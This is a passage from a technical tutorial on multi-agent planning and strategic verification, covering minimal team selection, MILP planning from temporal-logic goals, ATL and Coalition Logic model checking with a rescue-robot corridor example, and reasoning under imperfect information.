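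Identical agents can need one another even when the task requires no joint actions, such as lifting a beam together. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which burglars want to move a diamond from room 1 to room 2. Taking the diamond makes the security system lock the door of room 1, and the switch that opens it is in room 2. A burglar working alone gets locked in with the diamond. An identical partner waiting in room 2 can open the door, so two burglars can succeed without ever acting at the same time.

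Identical agents can need one another for two reasons. First, an agent may use up something it can't restore. For example, a robot with every necessary capability may still run out of battery. Second, an agent may be caught in a causal loop, as in the burglary. The burglar's position determines whether they can take the diamond, taking it locks the door, and the locked door prevents them from changing position.

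Such loops can be found by drawing a graph of the variables, such as the burglar's position and the state of the door. An arrow runs from v to w if some action changes w while requiring v to keep a certain value. A plain line joins two variables if some action changes both. A causal loop is a closed route that follows arrows forwards, may use lines in either direction, and includes at least one arrow.

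Zhang and colleagues prove that if neither cause is present and a team of identical agents can solve the problem, any one of them can solve it alone. By definition, the battery problem is absent exactly when every group of variables can get from any combination of values to any other, provided that the variables the group depends on can change freely. A group here means any set of variables that no plain line connects to a variable outside the set.

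The proof sorts the variables into levels. Without causal loops, changing a variable depends only on variables in its own level and the levels above. A single agent can therefore put the lowest level into its final state first, changing higher variables as needed. It can then do the same for the next level up without disturbing the finished level below.

The converse is false. Suppose all three rescue robots can search, lift, sweep and carry, so any one of them can carry out the whole rescue. Both causes are still present. Once *found* is true it can never become false again, so the variables can't move freely between all their values. There is also a causal loop between *clear* and *corridor*, because lifting changes both, and sweeping changes *corridor* but requires *clear*. Finding a possible cause is therefore only a reason to check directly whether a single robot can achieve the goal.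 The theorem also covers only plans with one action at a time and goals that don't mention the agents' own states, so it doesn't apply to the beam that takes two robots to lift, or to a goal that requires a robot at each exit.

When one agent isn't enough, the number of states an agent can be in can give an upper limit on how many agents are needed. To get this number, multiply together the number of values each of the agent's own variables can take. With one agent starting in each state, no agent ever has to change its own state. This works only if the agents can choose their starting states and no action changes an agent's own state together with anything else. A burglar's position has two possible values, so two burglars are enough. For robots with ten positions and two gripper settings, the limit is twenty, though far fewer may be enough.

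Another method, by Zhang and colleagues, merges agents with different capabilities into one imaginary agent that can turn into any of them. For example, a truck and a plane become a truck-plane that changes form at an airport, where both vehicles can be. If neither of the two causes is present and such meeting points connect all the agents, the merged agent can solve every problem that the team can. The planner then converts the merged agent's plan into one for the real agents, sending each to the place where its part begins.

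In one transport problem with six agents, merging reduced the number of actions from 54,912 to 9,152. The planner solved 51 of 52 large problems within half an hour each. One of the best planners from the 2015 competition, which Zhang and colleagues had fitted with the same search program, solved 41. On the competition's own problems the difference was small, 219 to 214, and the merged plans were somewhat worse.

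### Finding the smallest sufficient team

When agents cooperate fully, an extra agent can always stand idle, so adding one never makes a goal unreachable. If a team cannot achieve the goal, no smaller team within it can either, so those smaller teams don't need to be checked.

Suppose that two more robots are available to join Scout, Lifter and Carrier: Sweeper, which can only sweep, and Porter, which can only carry. The first check covers all five robots, and the next five each leave out one. Without Scout, *found* never appears in the quick test, and without Lifter, *clear* never appears, so every team that works must include both. The team still succeeds if any one of the other three is left out. Scout and Lifter aren't enough, because neither can add *out*, so the next checks add one robot to the pair. With Sweeper, the team fails the quick test. With Porter, it passes the quick test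 but fails the exact search, because no robot on the team can clear the corridor. With Carrier, it succeeds, so the smallest sufficient team has three robots. This procedure takes at most ten checks, whereas checking every possible team would take 31.

Removing robots one at a time until no more can be removed may leave a team that is larger than necessary. If Carrier is removed first, the procedure stops with Scout, Lifter, Sweeper and Porter. None of those four can be removed, even though another team of only three would suffice.

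Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of agents needed is also PSPACE-complete. Twenty robots can form more than a million teams, but there are far fewer to check if many of the robots are identical. If there are four kinds of robot with five of each, and all robots of a kind start in the same state, only the number of each kind matters. That leaves 1,296 combinations, including the empty one.

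The smallest team that can achieve the goal will fail if it loses any member, because if it could do without one, a smaller team would have been enough. It therefore isn't necessarily the team to send.

### Choosing a team from a temporal goal

When a goal is written in temporal logic, a planner can choose the team while it searches for the plan. Fang and Kress-Gazit do this for goals with bindings, which are numbers that mark the parts of a task the same agents must carry out. Each robot first works out on its own which sets of bindings it could hold throughout the task, starting with the full set of bindings and then trying smaller and smaller sets.

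The planner also translates the goal into an automaton whose moves specify what the robots with each binding must do. It starts with every robot on the team and searches the automaton for a route that satisfies the goal. At each move, it keeps only the robots that can do what at least one of their remaining bindings requires, and it continues as long as every binding still has at least one robot. The robots left at the end form the team.

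This produces a large team, which the user can then trim. In Fang and Kress-Gazit's farm example, the search keeps all four robots, though two would be enough. In another example with twenty robots, the lowest-cost team has two members and a total cost of 1.55. Requiring two robots for every binding, for redundancy, increases the team to four robots and the cost to 3.625.

They timed the method on teams of 3 to 20 robots, with thirty randomised simulations for each size, and on four robots with 3 to 10 bindings. The worst-case time for choosing the team is proportional to

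|E| · 2ᵐ · n

where |E| is the number of moves in the goal's automaton, m the number of bindings and n the number of robots. Increasing the team from 3 to 20 robots makes this less than seven times as large. Increasing the bindings from 3 to 10 multiplies the middle factor by 128. The method therefore suits a large pool of robots and a goal with few bindings.

Negative answers from Fang and Kress-Gazit's algorithm need more care. They state that it finds a feasible route if one exists, but their pseudocode doesn't seem to guarantee this. The search never explores the same move of the automaton twice, even if it reaches that move by another route with different robots still on the team. If the robots left on the first route can't finish the task, the search may therefore miss a second route whose robots could. The algorithm also rejects routes with a stage where robots can't wait for one another.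 It would be sensible to confirm a negative result with an exhaustive search before concluding that a team is insufficient.

Goals in Capability Temporal Logic, which specify numbers of robots and deadlines, need a different method. *Scalable and Robust Algorithms for Task-Based Coordination From High-Level Specifications (ScRATCHeS)* (Leahy, Serlin and colleagues, 2021) turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

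The main variables count how many robots with each combination of capabilities are in each region at each time step, and how many set off along each connection. Balance equations ensure that every robot leaving one place arrives at another after the travel time. Other variables are 1 if a requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a room needs m cameras and contains N, the link between the number and the yes-or-no variable z is

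N − Mz ≥ m − M

where M is some number larger than the team. With z = 1 this becomes N ≥ m, so the program can claim that the requirement holds only if there are enough cameras. With z = 0 it becomes N ≥ m − M, which is always true. Further inequalities combine these variables into tasks, and tasks into the full goal.

The program counts robots instead of representing each one separately, so adding fifty robots with the same capabilities as existing ones adds no variables. The number of variables grows with the number of regions, the number of capability combinations and the length of the mission. The solver normally maximises slack, the number of robots the team can spare, but any plan with slack of at least zero is enough to show that a plan exists.

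Leahy and colleagues also have a counterpart to the quick test, which they call capability excess. For one task, it is the smallest value, over all required capabilities, of

⌊number of robots with the capability ÷ number of regions⌋ − number needed in each region

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If two rooms each need two cameras and the team has three, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, and no plan can work. Leahy and colleagues use capability excess to narrow the solver's search, but since slack can never exceed it, a negative value for the full goal also proves that the team is insufficient.

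A positive value does not prove that the team's capabilities suffice, because the calculation assumes the whole team is available for each task. Suppose two rooms with different labels each need three lifting robots at the same time. A team with four such robots gets 4 − 3 = 1 for each task, although it would need six robots to do both.

Leahy and colleagues report that the solver typically detected impossible problems in under a second. A finding of impossibility applies only to the chosen time steps and planning period, and only up to the solver's numerical precision. Their model uses the longest time that any robot might need to cross a region, which makes a positive answer safer but may rule out a plan that faster robots could complete on time.

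Finding the best plan takes much longer. In *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic*, Cai, Huang and colleagues tested problems with five capabilities and five regions. With a planning period of 42 steps, the programs had about 11,000 variables, and the commercial solver Gurobi took 59.5 seconds on average. In a harder set with 50 steps, the programs had about 19,500 variables, and Gurobi took 746.9 seconds. The number of yes-or-no variables more than doubled, so the longer period probably doesn't explain the whole increase in solving time.

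Cai and colleagues trained a neural network to pick eight variables for the solver to decide first. This cut the average solving time on the 42-step problems by about 20 per cent, to 47.4 seconds, while picking variables at random slowed the solver. The network affects only the order of the search, so a bad choice can slow the solver but can't make it find a plan for an impossible mission. These times are for finding the plan with the most slack, so a check that stops at the first workable plan could be faster.

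The choice between the two methods depends mainly on the goal. Capability Temporal Logic can specify that two cameras must be in the cellar within twenty minutes, but not that the same robot must take both an earlier and a later measurement. Bindings can specify that the robot must be the same, but not the deadline.

If the program is still too large, Leahy, Jones and Vasile's method can split both the goal and the team into parts that can be planned independently. It uses an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Splitting makes planning much faster, but the conditions for a valid split are conservative, so a team may have a plan even when the solver finds no split. In that case, the undivided team still has to be checked.

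## Checking whether the team can succeed against interference

To check whether the team can guarantee its goal despite interference, the modeller adds every outsider that could interfere, such as the digger on the neighbouring plot, as a player with its own moves. The checker then looks for a team strategy that succeeds whatever those players do. This section still assumes that every agent knows the whole state, an assumption the next section drops.

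Alur and colleagues call a model of this kind a concurrent game structure. It has four parts:

- a finite set of players, including both the team members and the outsiders
- a finite set of states, with the facts that hold in each
- the moves each player has in each state (always at least one)
- a transition table, which gives exactly one next state for every combination of moves

All players choose their moves at the same time. The model can also represent games in which players take turns, by giving each player only one move to choose from when it isn't their turn.

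A player's strategy picks a move for every finite sequence of states the game may have gone through so far. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p

is true in a state if the members of A have strategies, one each, that make every possible run from that state reach p. A run is possible if A's members follow their strategies throughout and the other players make any moves they like. The order matters here. The team fixes one joint strategy, and that strategy has to work against every behaviour of the rest. It isn't enough that each behaviour has some answer that would have worked.

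### The corridor game

Suppose Carrier has the person on board and can leave through corridor A or corridor B. At each step, Carrier takes A, takes B or waits. At the same time, the digger may block one corridor, and Scout may hold one open, which makes a block there harmless. If Carrier enters a blocked corridor that Scout isn't holding, it gets stuck permanently. If it enters any other corridor, it gets out. If it waits, the block clears and the next step starts from the same position. The game has three states, *inside*, *stuck* and *out*. Each of the three players has three moves in *inside*, which makes 27 combinations.

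The carrier alone can't ensure that it gets out. If its strategy is to take corridor A at some step, there is a run in which the digger blocks A then, and the same is true of B. If it always waits, it stays inside. Although each block leaves one corridor open, the carrier can't pick a corridor that works against every block.

Scout and Carrier together can ensure it, because Carrier can take A while Scout holds A. They could also both use B, so the positive answer depends on their agreeing which one to use. If Carrier takes A while Scout holds B, the digger can still trap Carrier. The two robots are in much the same position as the generals in Hawke's puzzle, who also count as able under ATL.

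Scout and the digger can't ensure that Carrier stays in, even though Carrier can't ensure that it gets out. They have to choose their moves without knowing Carrier's, and Carrier may take the corridor they left open. Alur and colleagues give a similar example with two players and note that this kind of stalemate can't occur when players take turns. If the digger had to block a corridor first and Carrier could see which one, Carrier could always leave by the other. The digger could always stop Carrier if Carrier had to commit first. A modeller therefore has to find out who can react to whom, because the order of moves can reverse the answer.

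The set of possible runs doesn't determine whether a team can succeed against interference. In another of Alur and colleagues' examples, a process sets one variable and its environment sets a second. In one version the environment sets its variable independently, while in the other it can react to the process within the same step. Both versions allow the same runs, but only in the second can the environment keep the two variables equal at all times.

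### What a coalition can force in one step

Pauly's Coalition Logic covers a single step of such a game. Its formula ⟨C⟩p means that coalition C can guarantee that p holds in the next state. The equivalent ATL formula is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X p, where X means "in the next state". A coalition can force a set of states if it has a joint action that guarantees the next state is in that set, whatever the other agents do. The table lists the smallest sets that each coalition can force from *inside*.

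| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force | Can ensure exit |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | {inside, stuck, out} | no |
| Scout | {inside, stuck, out} | no |
| digger | {inside, out} | no |
| Carrier | {inside}, {stuck, out} | no |
| Scout, digger | {inside, out} | no |
| Scout, Carrier | {inside}, {out} | yes |
| Carrier, digger | {inside}, {out} | yes |
| all three | {inside}, {stuck}, {out} | yes |

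Three of the eight coalitions can ensure the exit. One is Carrier and the digger, who succeed because the digger can leave Carrier's corridor alone.

Coalition Logic has a rule for combining the powers of separate coalitions. If C₁ and C₂ have no members in common, then

(⟨C₁⟩p ∧ ⟨C₂⟩q) → ⟨C₁ ∪ C₂⟩(p ∧ q)

The rule holds because C₁'s joint action brings about p whatever everyone else does, and "everyone else" includes C₂. Both coalitions can therefore carry out their joint actions in the same step. This reasoning fails if the coalitions share a member. Scout can guarantee that corridor A is passable, and it can guarantee that B is passable, but it can't guarantee both because it can hold only one of them. A second robot like Scout could hold the other. Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* proves that a set of axioms and rules for the logic is complete, which means that every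 formula true in all the logic's models follows from them.

The rule can prove that a group has a power, but not that it lacks one. According to the table, Scout alone can force nothing more precise than "inside, stuck or out", and Carrier alone can force "stuck or out". Combining these gives only "stuck or out", although the two robots can force "out" together.

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions in Pauly's models and presents a logic that does without them:

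- Every coalition always has some joint action available.
- If two coalitions have no common members, any joint action of one is available together with any joint action of the other.
- Once all the agents have chosen, only one outcome is possible.

Real robots can break all three assumptions. A robot with a flat battery can't act, two robots may each fit through a doorway but not side by side, and a gripper sometimes slips. Concurrent game structures make the same assumptions, but a modeller can work around them. The robot with the flat battery gets a "do nothing" move, and if both robots enter the doorway, the next state is one in which they have collided. For the gripper, the modeller adds a player called nature, whose move determines whether it slips.

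### Working backwards from the goal

The algorithm for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p repeats the one-step check, starting from the goal:

1. Put all states in which p holds into a set W.
2. Find every state outside W in which the team has a joint action that leads into W whatever the others do. Add these states to W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The team can ensure p from exactly the states in W. The procedure always stops, because the model has finitely many states and each round except the last adds at least one.

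For Scout and Carrier in the corridor game, W starts as {out}. The first round adds *inside*, since both robots can choose A. The second round adds nothing, because no move leads out of *stuck*. For Carrier alone, the first round adds nothing, because taking either corridor may lead to *stuck* and waiting leads back to *inside*.

The original rescue takes more rounds. There is only one corridor, and the digger gets a turn after every move by the robots. W starts with all states where the person is outside. The first round adds the states where *clear* and *corridor* hold and it is the robots' turn, since Carrier can then carry the person out. A round can add a state where it is the digger's turn only if every move the digger can make leads into W. The digger can always tip rubble into the corridor, so the second round adds nothing, and the starting state stays outside W.

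Suppose the digger has only one load of rubble left. The model has to record this as an extra fact, and the robots can then outlast the digger by sweeping twice. The starting state joins W in round 9, after counting five moves by the robots (search, lift, sweep, sweep again, carry) and the digger's four turns in between. Each further load adds two rounds, one for the digger's turn and one for another sweep. In general, if a state joins W in round n, the team can force the goal from that state within n steps.

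If the checker also records the joint action that let it add each state, it produces a winning strategy as well as an answer. Alur and colleagues point out that for ATL goals such a strategy needs no memory, because the current state alone determines what each robot should do. A negative answer is harder to explain. A single failed run doesn't prove that the team can't succeed, because the team might have acted differently. In a turn-taking game, the checker can instead return a strategy that the outsiders can use to stop the team every time. The corridor game shows that such a strategy may not exist when players move at the same time.

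To check the "always" formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p, the algorithm starts with all states in which p holds and deletes those in which the team has no joint action that is sure to keep the game inside the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. In the corridor game, Carrier alone can ensure G ¬stuck, but only by waiting forever.

Listing every coalition that can succeed takes one run of the algorithm per coalition, and the number of runs grows much faster when a goal involves two unknown teams. *Group Synthesis for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Jones, Knapik and colleagues, gives the example of a team that must capture a position and hold it so that a rival team can't force its way in. With six agents, trying every pair of teams takes 4,096 checks. The paper's method instead records, for each state, the set of team choices for which the formula holds there, and calculates with these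 sets directly. For this formula, it needs 128 ordinary calculations and 64 more elaborate ones.

### Goals that ATL cannot express

ATL allows exactly one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Suppose that Scout's battery is good for one more trip, either to the cellar or to the attic. The ATL formula

⟨⟨Scout⟩⟩F cellar ∧ ⟨⟨Scout⟩⟩F attic

is true, although Scout can't visit both. Each half of the formula may use a different strategy. The formula that requires one strategy for both visits is

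⟨⟨Scout⟩⟩(F cellar ∧ F attic)

This belongs to ATL*, an extension in which any LTL formula can follow ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

Goals that must come true infinitely often also need ATL*. Suppose that Scout carries a single signal flare. Scout can satisfy the ATL formula ⟨⟨Scout⟩⟩G⟨⟨Scout⟩⟩F flare by never firing, because the formula only requires that Scout always remain able to fire. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨Scout⟩⟩GF flare is false, because it requires Scout to be able to fire infinitely often with only one flare.

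Some combined goals can be written in ATL. "Get the person out, and don't enter the room with the gas leak before then" becomes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(¬gas U out), where U means "until". The algorithm is the same as for F, except that step 2 adds only states where ¬gas holds. Looking for such a formula is worthwhile because ATL* takes much more computation to check. Alur and colleagues prove that ATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The function 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. For formulas of bounded length, the time is polynomial in the size of the game, so a short ATL* formula may still be practical to check.

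ATL* checkers usually begin by translating the LTL part of the formula into an automaton that tracks a run's progress towards satisfying it. They combine this automaton with the team's game to get a parity game, in which every position has a number. In one common version, the team wins an infinite run if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. The automaton also serves as the team's memory. If a robot has to visit two rooms, for example, the automaton records which it has already visited.

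Strategy Logic names strategies and assigns them to agents, so a formula can require two identical search robots to follow the same strategy, or require that no robot could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. ATL* can't express either requirement, because each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ introduces new strategies that the formula can't refer to later. Checking Strategy Logic is nonelementary, meaning the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Its one-goal fragment, SL[1G], is more expressive than ATL* but has the same 2EXPTIME complexity.

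### Why "polynomial" misleads

Checking an ATL formula of length ℓ takes time on the order of m · ℓ, where m is the number of entries in the transition table. The table has an entry for every combination of moves in every state, so m can be enormous. Ten robots with five moves each have nearly ten million combinations per state. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* shows that when the number of agents is not fixed in advance, checking ATL on concurrent game structures is complete for Δ₃ᵖ, a complexity class that contains NP and has no known polynomial-time method.

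The number of states is the other problem, because people give the checker a short description rather than a list of states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* that an algorithm can be polynomial in the number of states without being polynomial in the length of the description.

Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, measured the difficulty relative to the size of such a compact description. They used a simple language of rules, each giving a condition and the changes an agent may make when it holds. With perfect information, checking ATL in this setting is EXP-complete, and checking Coalition Logic is PSPACE-complete. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so any ATL checker must take exponential time on some descriptions.

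The existence question, by comparison, is PSPACE-complete for compact descriptions. PSPACE is contained in EXP, and most researchers believe it is smaller, so allowing for opponents probably makes the worst case harder. This is a further reason to run the existence check first.

### What current tools can handle

Many checkers store a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram rather than listing the states one at a time. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests that can stay small even when the set is huge. MCMAS, a widely used open-source checker for ATL, works this way.

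Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025) compared MCMAS 1.3.0 with their own additions to the tool COOL in *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*. COOL lists the states, but it can replace the transition table with the sets that each coalition can force, as in the table for the corridor game. This helps when many joint actions have the same effect. In one of their test games, every agent picks a number, and the sum, together with the previous state's number, determines which of ten states comes next. Four agents with ten numbers each have 10,000 combinations of moves but only ten possible outcomes. COOL overtook MCMAS on this game as the number of moves and agents increased. The comparison excludes the time taken to convert the model, which also grew sharply.

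In the other game, each castle's knights either attack or defend, and almost every combination of moves leads to a different outcome. MCMAS was faster throughout on this game. A rescue site with many interchangeable robots is probably more like the number game, while one where every robot's position matters is more like the castle game.

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool of the same name for ATL\*. The paper describes the tool as the first to cover the full logic on infinite runs, but COOL, published a few months earlier, already handled a more expressive language that contains ATL\*, although a user would first have to translate the formula. The paper compares ATL\*AS with the version of MCMAS for SL[1G] on a problem where several processes compete for a resource, and the property checked is that each process can ensure that it never waits forever.

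| Processes | Time with MCMAS-SL[1G] | Time with ATL\*AS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 s | 0.94 s |
| 3 | 3.96 s | 1.63 s |
| 4 | 3 min 54 s | 3.17 s |
| 5 | 1 h 12 min | 6.85 s |
| 6 | 16 h 54 min | 21.4 s |

With six processes, MCMAS-SL[1G] took about 2,800 times as long as ATL\*AS. This is a large improvement, but less than the "four orders of magnitude" that Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli claim. Even the largest model has only 257 states, and MCMAS-SL[1G], the older tool, was built for a more general logic.

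ATL\*AS can handle much larger models if every run ends after a limited number of steps, which is a reasonable assumption for robots with batteries. On a simple counting game with more than three million states, it finished in under an hour and a half. A version that listed the states individually needed over 27 hours for fewer than 500,000 states. Long formulas remained a problem even on a model with about a thousand states. When the goal required events to happen in a particular order, the tool could handle 18 events, but at 19 all three programs it uses to build the automaton ran out of resources.

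The tool can also calculate how many resources a team needs. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli used it to find the smallest shared budget that guaranteed two defenders success after ten steps in a simulated attack on five servers. The budget was between 10 and 14, depending on the rule for how suspicious the defenders had to be before they could act. Real defenders can't see everything, and these rules only approximate that, so the result isn't a proof for defenders with limited information.

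The formula in this test also guarantees less than it seems to. It is

⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised₁

which means that the defenders can ensure that, from some moment on, server 1 is never compromised. On a run that ends, this only requires the server to be clean in the last state. An attacker who copied the data at step five and lost access at step nine would still satisfy it. If the data must stay secret, the right operator is G by itself.

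### When to treat outsiders as hostile

The ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ test assumes that everyone outside A may do whatever hurts the team most. This includes friendly robots, so Scout counts as an opponent when the test is for Carrier alone. Such caution makes sense when nobody knows what the outsiders will do, or when one bad move can't be undone, as in the corridor game. Alur and colleagues also point out that if a component can ensure a goal whatever its surroundings do, it can still do so in any larger system that contains it. But if a plan depends on everyone's cooperation, adding a component may make it impossible.

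The same caution can lead a verifier to reject a capable team. Alur and colleagues describe a train that must ask a controller for permission to enter a crossing. The controller can grant the request, refuse it or postpone the decision. The train can't ensure on its own that it will ever enter, because the controller may refuse forever. But a controller that refuses forever is broken, so it seems wrong to count this as the train's failure.

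They deal with this by adding a fairness constraint, an assumption that a player won't neglect some move forever. Under weak fairness, a player who could make the move at every step from some point on must eventually make it. This doesn't help the train, because each refusal sends it back to a state where there is no request to grant, so the controller never has the chance continuously. Under strong fairness, a player who gets the chance infinitely often must take it infinitely often. The train can then ensure its entry by asking again after each refusal.

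The digger with unlimited rubble behaves like the controller. Under a strong fairness constraint, if it keeps getting the chance to leave a freshly swept corridor alone, it must sometimes do so. The robots can then ensure the rescue by sweeping until it does. No such assumption helps Carrier in the two-corridor game, because Carrier gets only one attempt. The digger could be fair for a thousand steps while Carrier waits and still block the corridor that Carrier finally takes.

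Alur and colleagues show that ATL checking remains polynomial in the size of the game with weak fairness constraints but becomes PSPACE-complete with strong ones, unless the number of strong constraints is bounded.

It may seem simpler to put the assumption into the goal, as in

⟨⟨team⟩⟩(GF corridor → F out)

meaning "if the corridor is passable again and again, the person gets out". But the team can make this true without rescuing anyone. Lifter drops its rubble in the corridor, Carrier never sweeps it, and the "if" part is false. An assumption of this kind should concern only what the outsiders do, not something the team can influence.

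The test ignores how likely chance events are. If nature is modelled as a player who decides whether Lifter's gripper slips, the gripper may slip every time, so the team fails the test even if real slips happen only once in a thousand lifts. Random choices by the team don't help it pass either. If Carrier tossed a coin to choose its corridor and the digger couldn't predict the result, Carrier would get out at least half the time, but the answer in ATL would still be no. These cases need a model with probabilities.

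When a team fails the test, it helps to find out which of the outsiders' moves defeat it before sending for another robot. Some of those moves may be physically impossible, and the modeller can delete them. If the digger's supply of rubble is limited, the model should include the limit. If the table of coalitions shows that Carrier and the digger can ensure the exit together, someone could ask the digger's driver to promise to cooperate. Anyone who reports the result should then say that it depends on the driver keeping that promise.

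## Checking what the team can do with what its members know

The previous check assumed that every agent sees the whole state, so a strategy could send Carrier through corridor A if A was open and through B if it wasn't, even if Carrier couldn't tell whether A was open. A real robot has to choose its move based on what it can observe.

This version of the two-corridor example has no digger, and one of the corridors has collapsed. Scout can see which one, but Carrier, waiting inside with the person, can't. At each step, Carrier can take corridor A, take corridor B or wait. If it enters the collapsed corridor, it gets stuck permanently. The model has four states: *A open*, *B open*, *stuck* and *out*.

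In both starting states, one of Carrier's moves leads straight out, so the backwards algorithm from the previous section reports that Carrier alone can ensure its exit. Its strategy is to take A in the state *A open* and B in the state *B open*. Carrier can't follow this strategy because it can't tell the two states apart from where it stands.

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. If s ∼ₐ s′ means that agent a can't distinguish state s from state s′, then a strategy σ for a is uniform when

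s ∼ₐ s′ implies σ(s) = σ(s′)

There are nine ways to assign Carrier's three moves to the two starting states, but only three of them are uniform.

| Carrier's move in both states | Result if A is open | Result if B is open |
|---|---|---|
| take A | out | stuck |
| take B | stuck | out |
| wait | stays inside | stays inside |

None of the three gets Carrier out in both cases. Remembering earlier steps wouldn't help either, since Carrier sees nothing new while it waits.

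The model must offer Carrier the same moves in both states. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) requires this of every model, as do He and colleagues. The original rescue table violates this condition because Carrier can carry only when *corridor* holds. A robot that knew which of its moves were available could infer whether the corridor was clear. For this check, the modeller should replace "carry" with "try to carry", which is always available and fails if the corridor is blocked.

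### What a one-bit message is worth

Suppose Scout now has a radio and can send "A" or "B". Sending a message is an action like any other, except that it affects what another agent observes. Carrier's state records the letter from the next step on. The two robots then have a joint strategy in which each part is uniform. Scout sends the letter of the open corridor while Carrier waits, and Carrier then takes the corridor with that letter. Carrier gets out in two steps from either starting state.

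The model doesn't define what the letters mean. The opposite code, in which Scout names the collapsed corridor and Carrier takes the other one, works just as well, and the checker may return either code. If Scout uses one code and Carrier the other, Carrier gets stuck every time, so they have to agree on the code beforehand.

Running the check with and without the message shows how much the message helps. A useful measure is the number of starting states that a single joint strategy can handle, which is one of two without the message and both with it. If there were eight corridors and only one was open, the team could handle one case without a message, two with one bit, four with two bits and all eight with three. A report of Scout's battery level wouldn't change any of these numbers, so it wouldn't help the team achieve this goal.

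### Success from the actual state and from every possible state

A checker that allows only uniform strategies can still overestimate what Carrier can do. The uniform strategy "take A" succeeds if A is open, and "take B", which is also uniform, succeeds if B is open. Carrier therefore has what logicians call objective ability in both states, although it would have to guess which strategy to use.

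Subjective ability, as He and colleagues define it, is stricter because the same joint strategy must succeed from every state that at least one team member considers possible. Without the message, neither Carrier alone nor the team of Scout and Carrier has this ability in either state. The team lacks it even though Scout can rule out one of the states, because Carrier can't. With the message, the team has subjective ability.

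For a mission, subjective ability is usually the right one to check. Jamroga and colleagues compare it to a card game in which a player needs a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents may hold. Objective ability is still useful to an observer who wants to know whether success is possible at all.

If a tool supports only the objective reading, the modeller can add an earlier, artificial starting state, described by Jamroga and colleagues, in which a dummy player outside the team chooses which of the possible states is the real one. A strategy that succeeds from there has to work whichever corridor the dummy player collapses. Checking *A open* and *B open* separately isn't equivalent, because the checker may use a different strategy for each.

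### What a group can know

An agent knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent considers possible. There are several ways to combine what the members of a group know.

Distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they pooled all their information. A state remains possible for the group only if no member can rule it out. Common knowledge is what every member knows, every member knows that every member knows, and so on without end. To test whether a statement is common knowledge, a checker starts from the actual state and repeatedly moves to any state that some member can't distinguish from the current one. The statement is common knowledge if it holds in every state reachable this way.

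The table applies these definitions to the statement "A is open", in a case where it is true and Scout sends only true messages.

| Kind of knowledge | Before the message | After Carrier receives it over an unreliable radio | After Carrier receives it over a reliable radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's individual knowledge | no | yes | yes |
| distributed knowledge | yes | yes | yes |
| common knowledge | no | no | yes |

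Because the radio is unreliable, Scout can't rule out that its message was lost. If it was lost, Carrier would consider it possible that B is open. So it isn't common knowledge that A is open, even though both robots know it.

This doesn't matter for leaving the building. Carrier has to act on the information and Scout doesn't, so Carrier's individual knowledge is enough. Distributed knowledge shows whether messages could help at all. If the pooled information doesn't reveal which corridor is open, a better radio won't help and the team needs another sensor.

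Common knowledge matters when agents must act together and acting alone would be disastrous. Hawke's two generals couldn't communicate, but suppose they have a messenger who may be captured. They want a rule under which they sometimes attack, never attack alone, and stay in camp if no message gets through. No such rule exists. Among the runs in which both attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last delivered message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks even if it is lost. The receiver must then attack without it too, or the sender would attack alone. But then there is a run in which both attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the run.

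Naumov and Tao mention this puzzle as a case where a team may need common knowledge to have a strategy. They contrast it with a panel of experts, which does best by relying on its members' combined knowledge.

### Know-how based on pooled knowledge

The logic that Naumov and Tao built in 2017 follows the panel of experts. It has three operators for a coalition C and a statement p:

- S_C p: C can force p in the next state (Pauly's ⟨C⟩p).
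- K_C p: p is distributed knowledge in C.
- H_C p: C has a single joint action that makes p true from every state its pooled knowledge leaves possible.

In the corridor model without a radio, S_Carrier *out* is true because one of the corridors is open. Carrier knows this, so K_Carrier S_Carrier *out* is also true. H_Carrier *out* is false. Naumov and Tao illustrate the same situation with a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, with no sign showing which is which.

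A team that is unsure which state it is in can still know how to reach its goal if the same action works in every state it considers possible. Naumov and Tao describe three agents, a, b and c, who vote to go left or right, with the majority deciding. In one state, a and b together don't know how to reach the goal because they can't rule out another state where they would need to vote the opposite way. In the same state, b and c do know how. They are also unsure which state they are in, but voting right works in both states they consider possible.

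The logic has a complete set of axioms. They imply that if a coalition knows how to achieve something, it also knows that it knows how. Two coalitions with no members in common can combine their know-how, much as they can combine their powers in Pauly's Coalition Logic.

This logic covers only one step, whereas a rescue takes several. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) lets a group follow a strategy of many steps. The strategy assigns an action to each situation the group can distinguish by pooling its members' knowledge. The group knows how to achieve p if some strategy is sure to end after finitely many steps with the group knowing that p is true.

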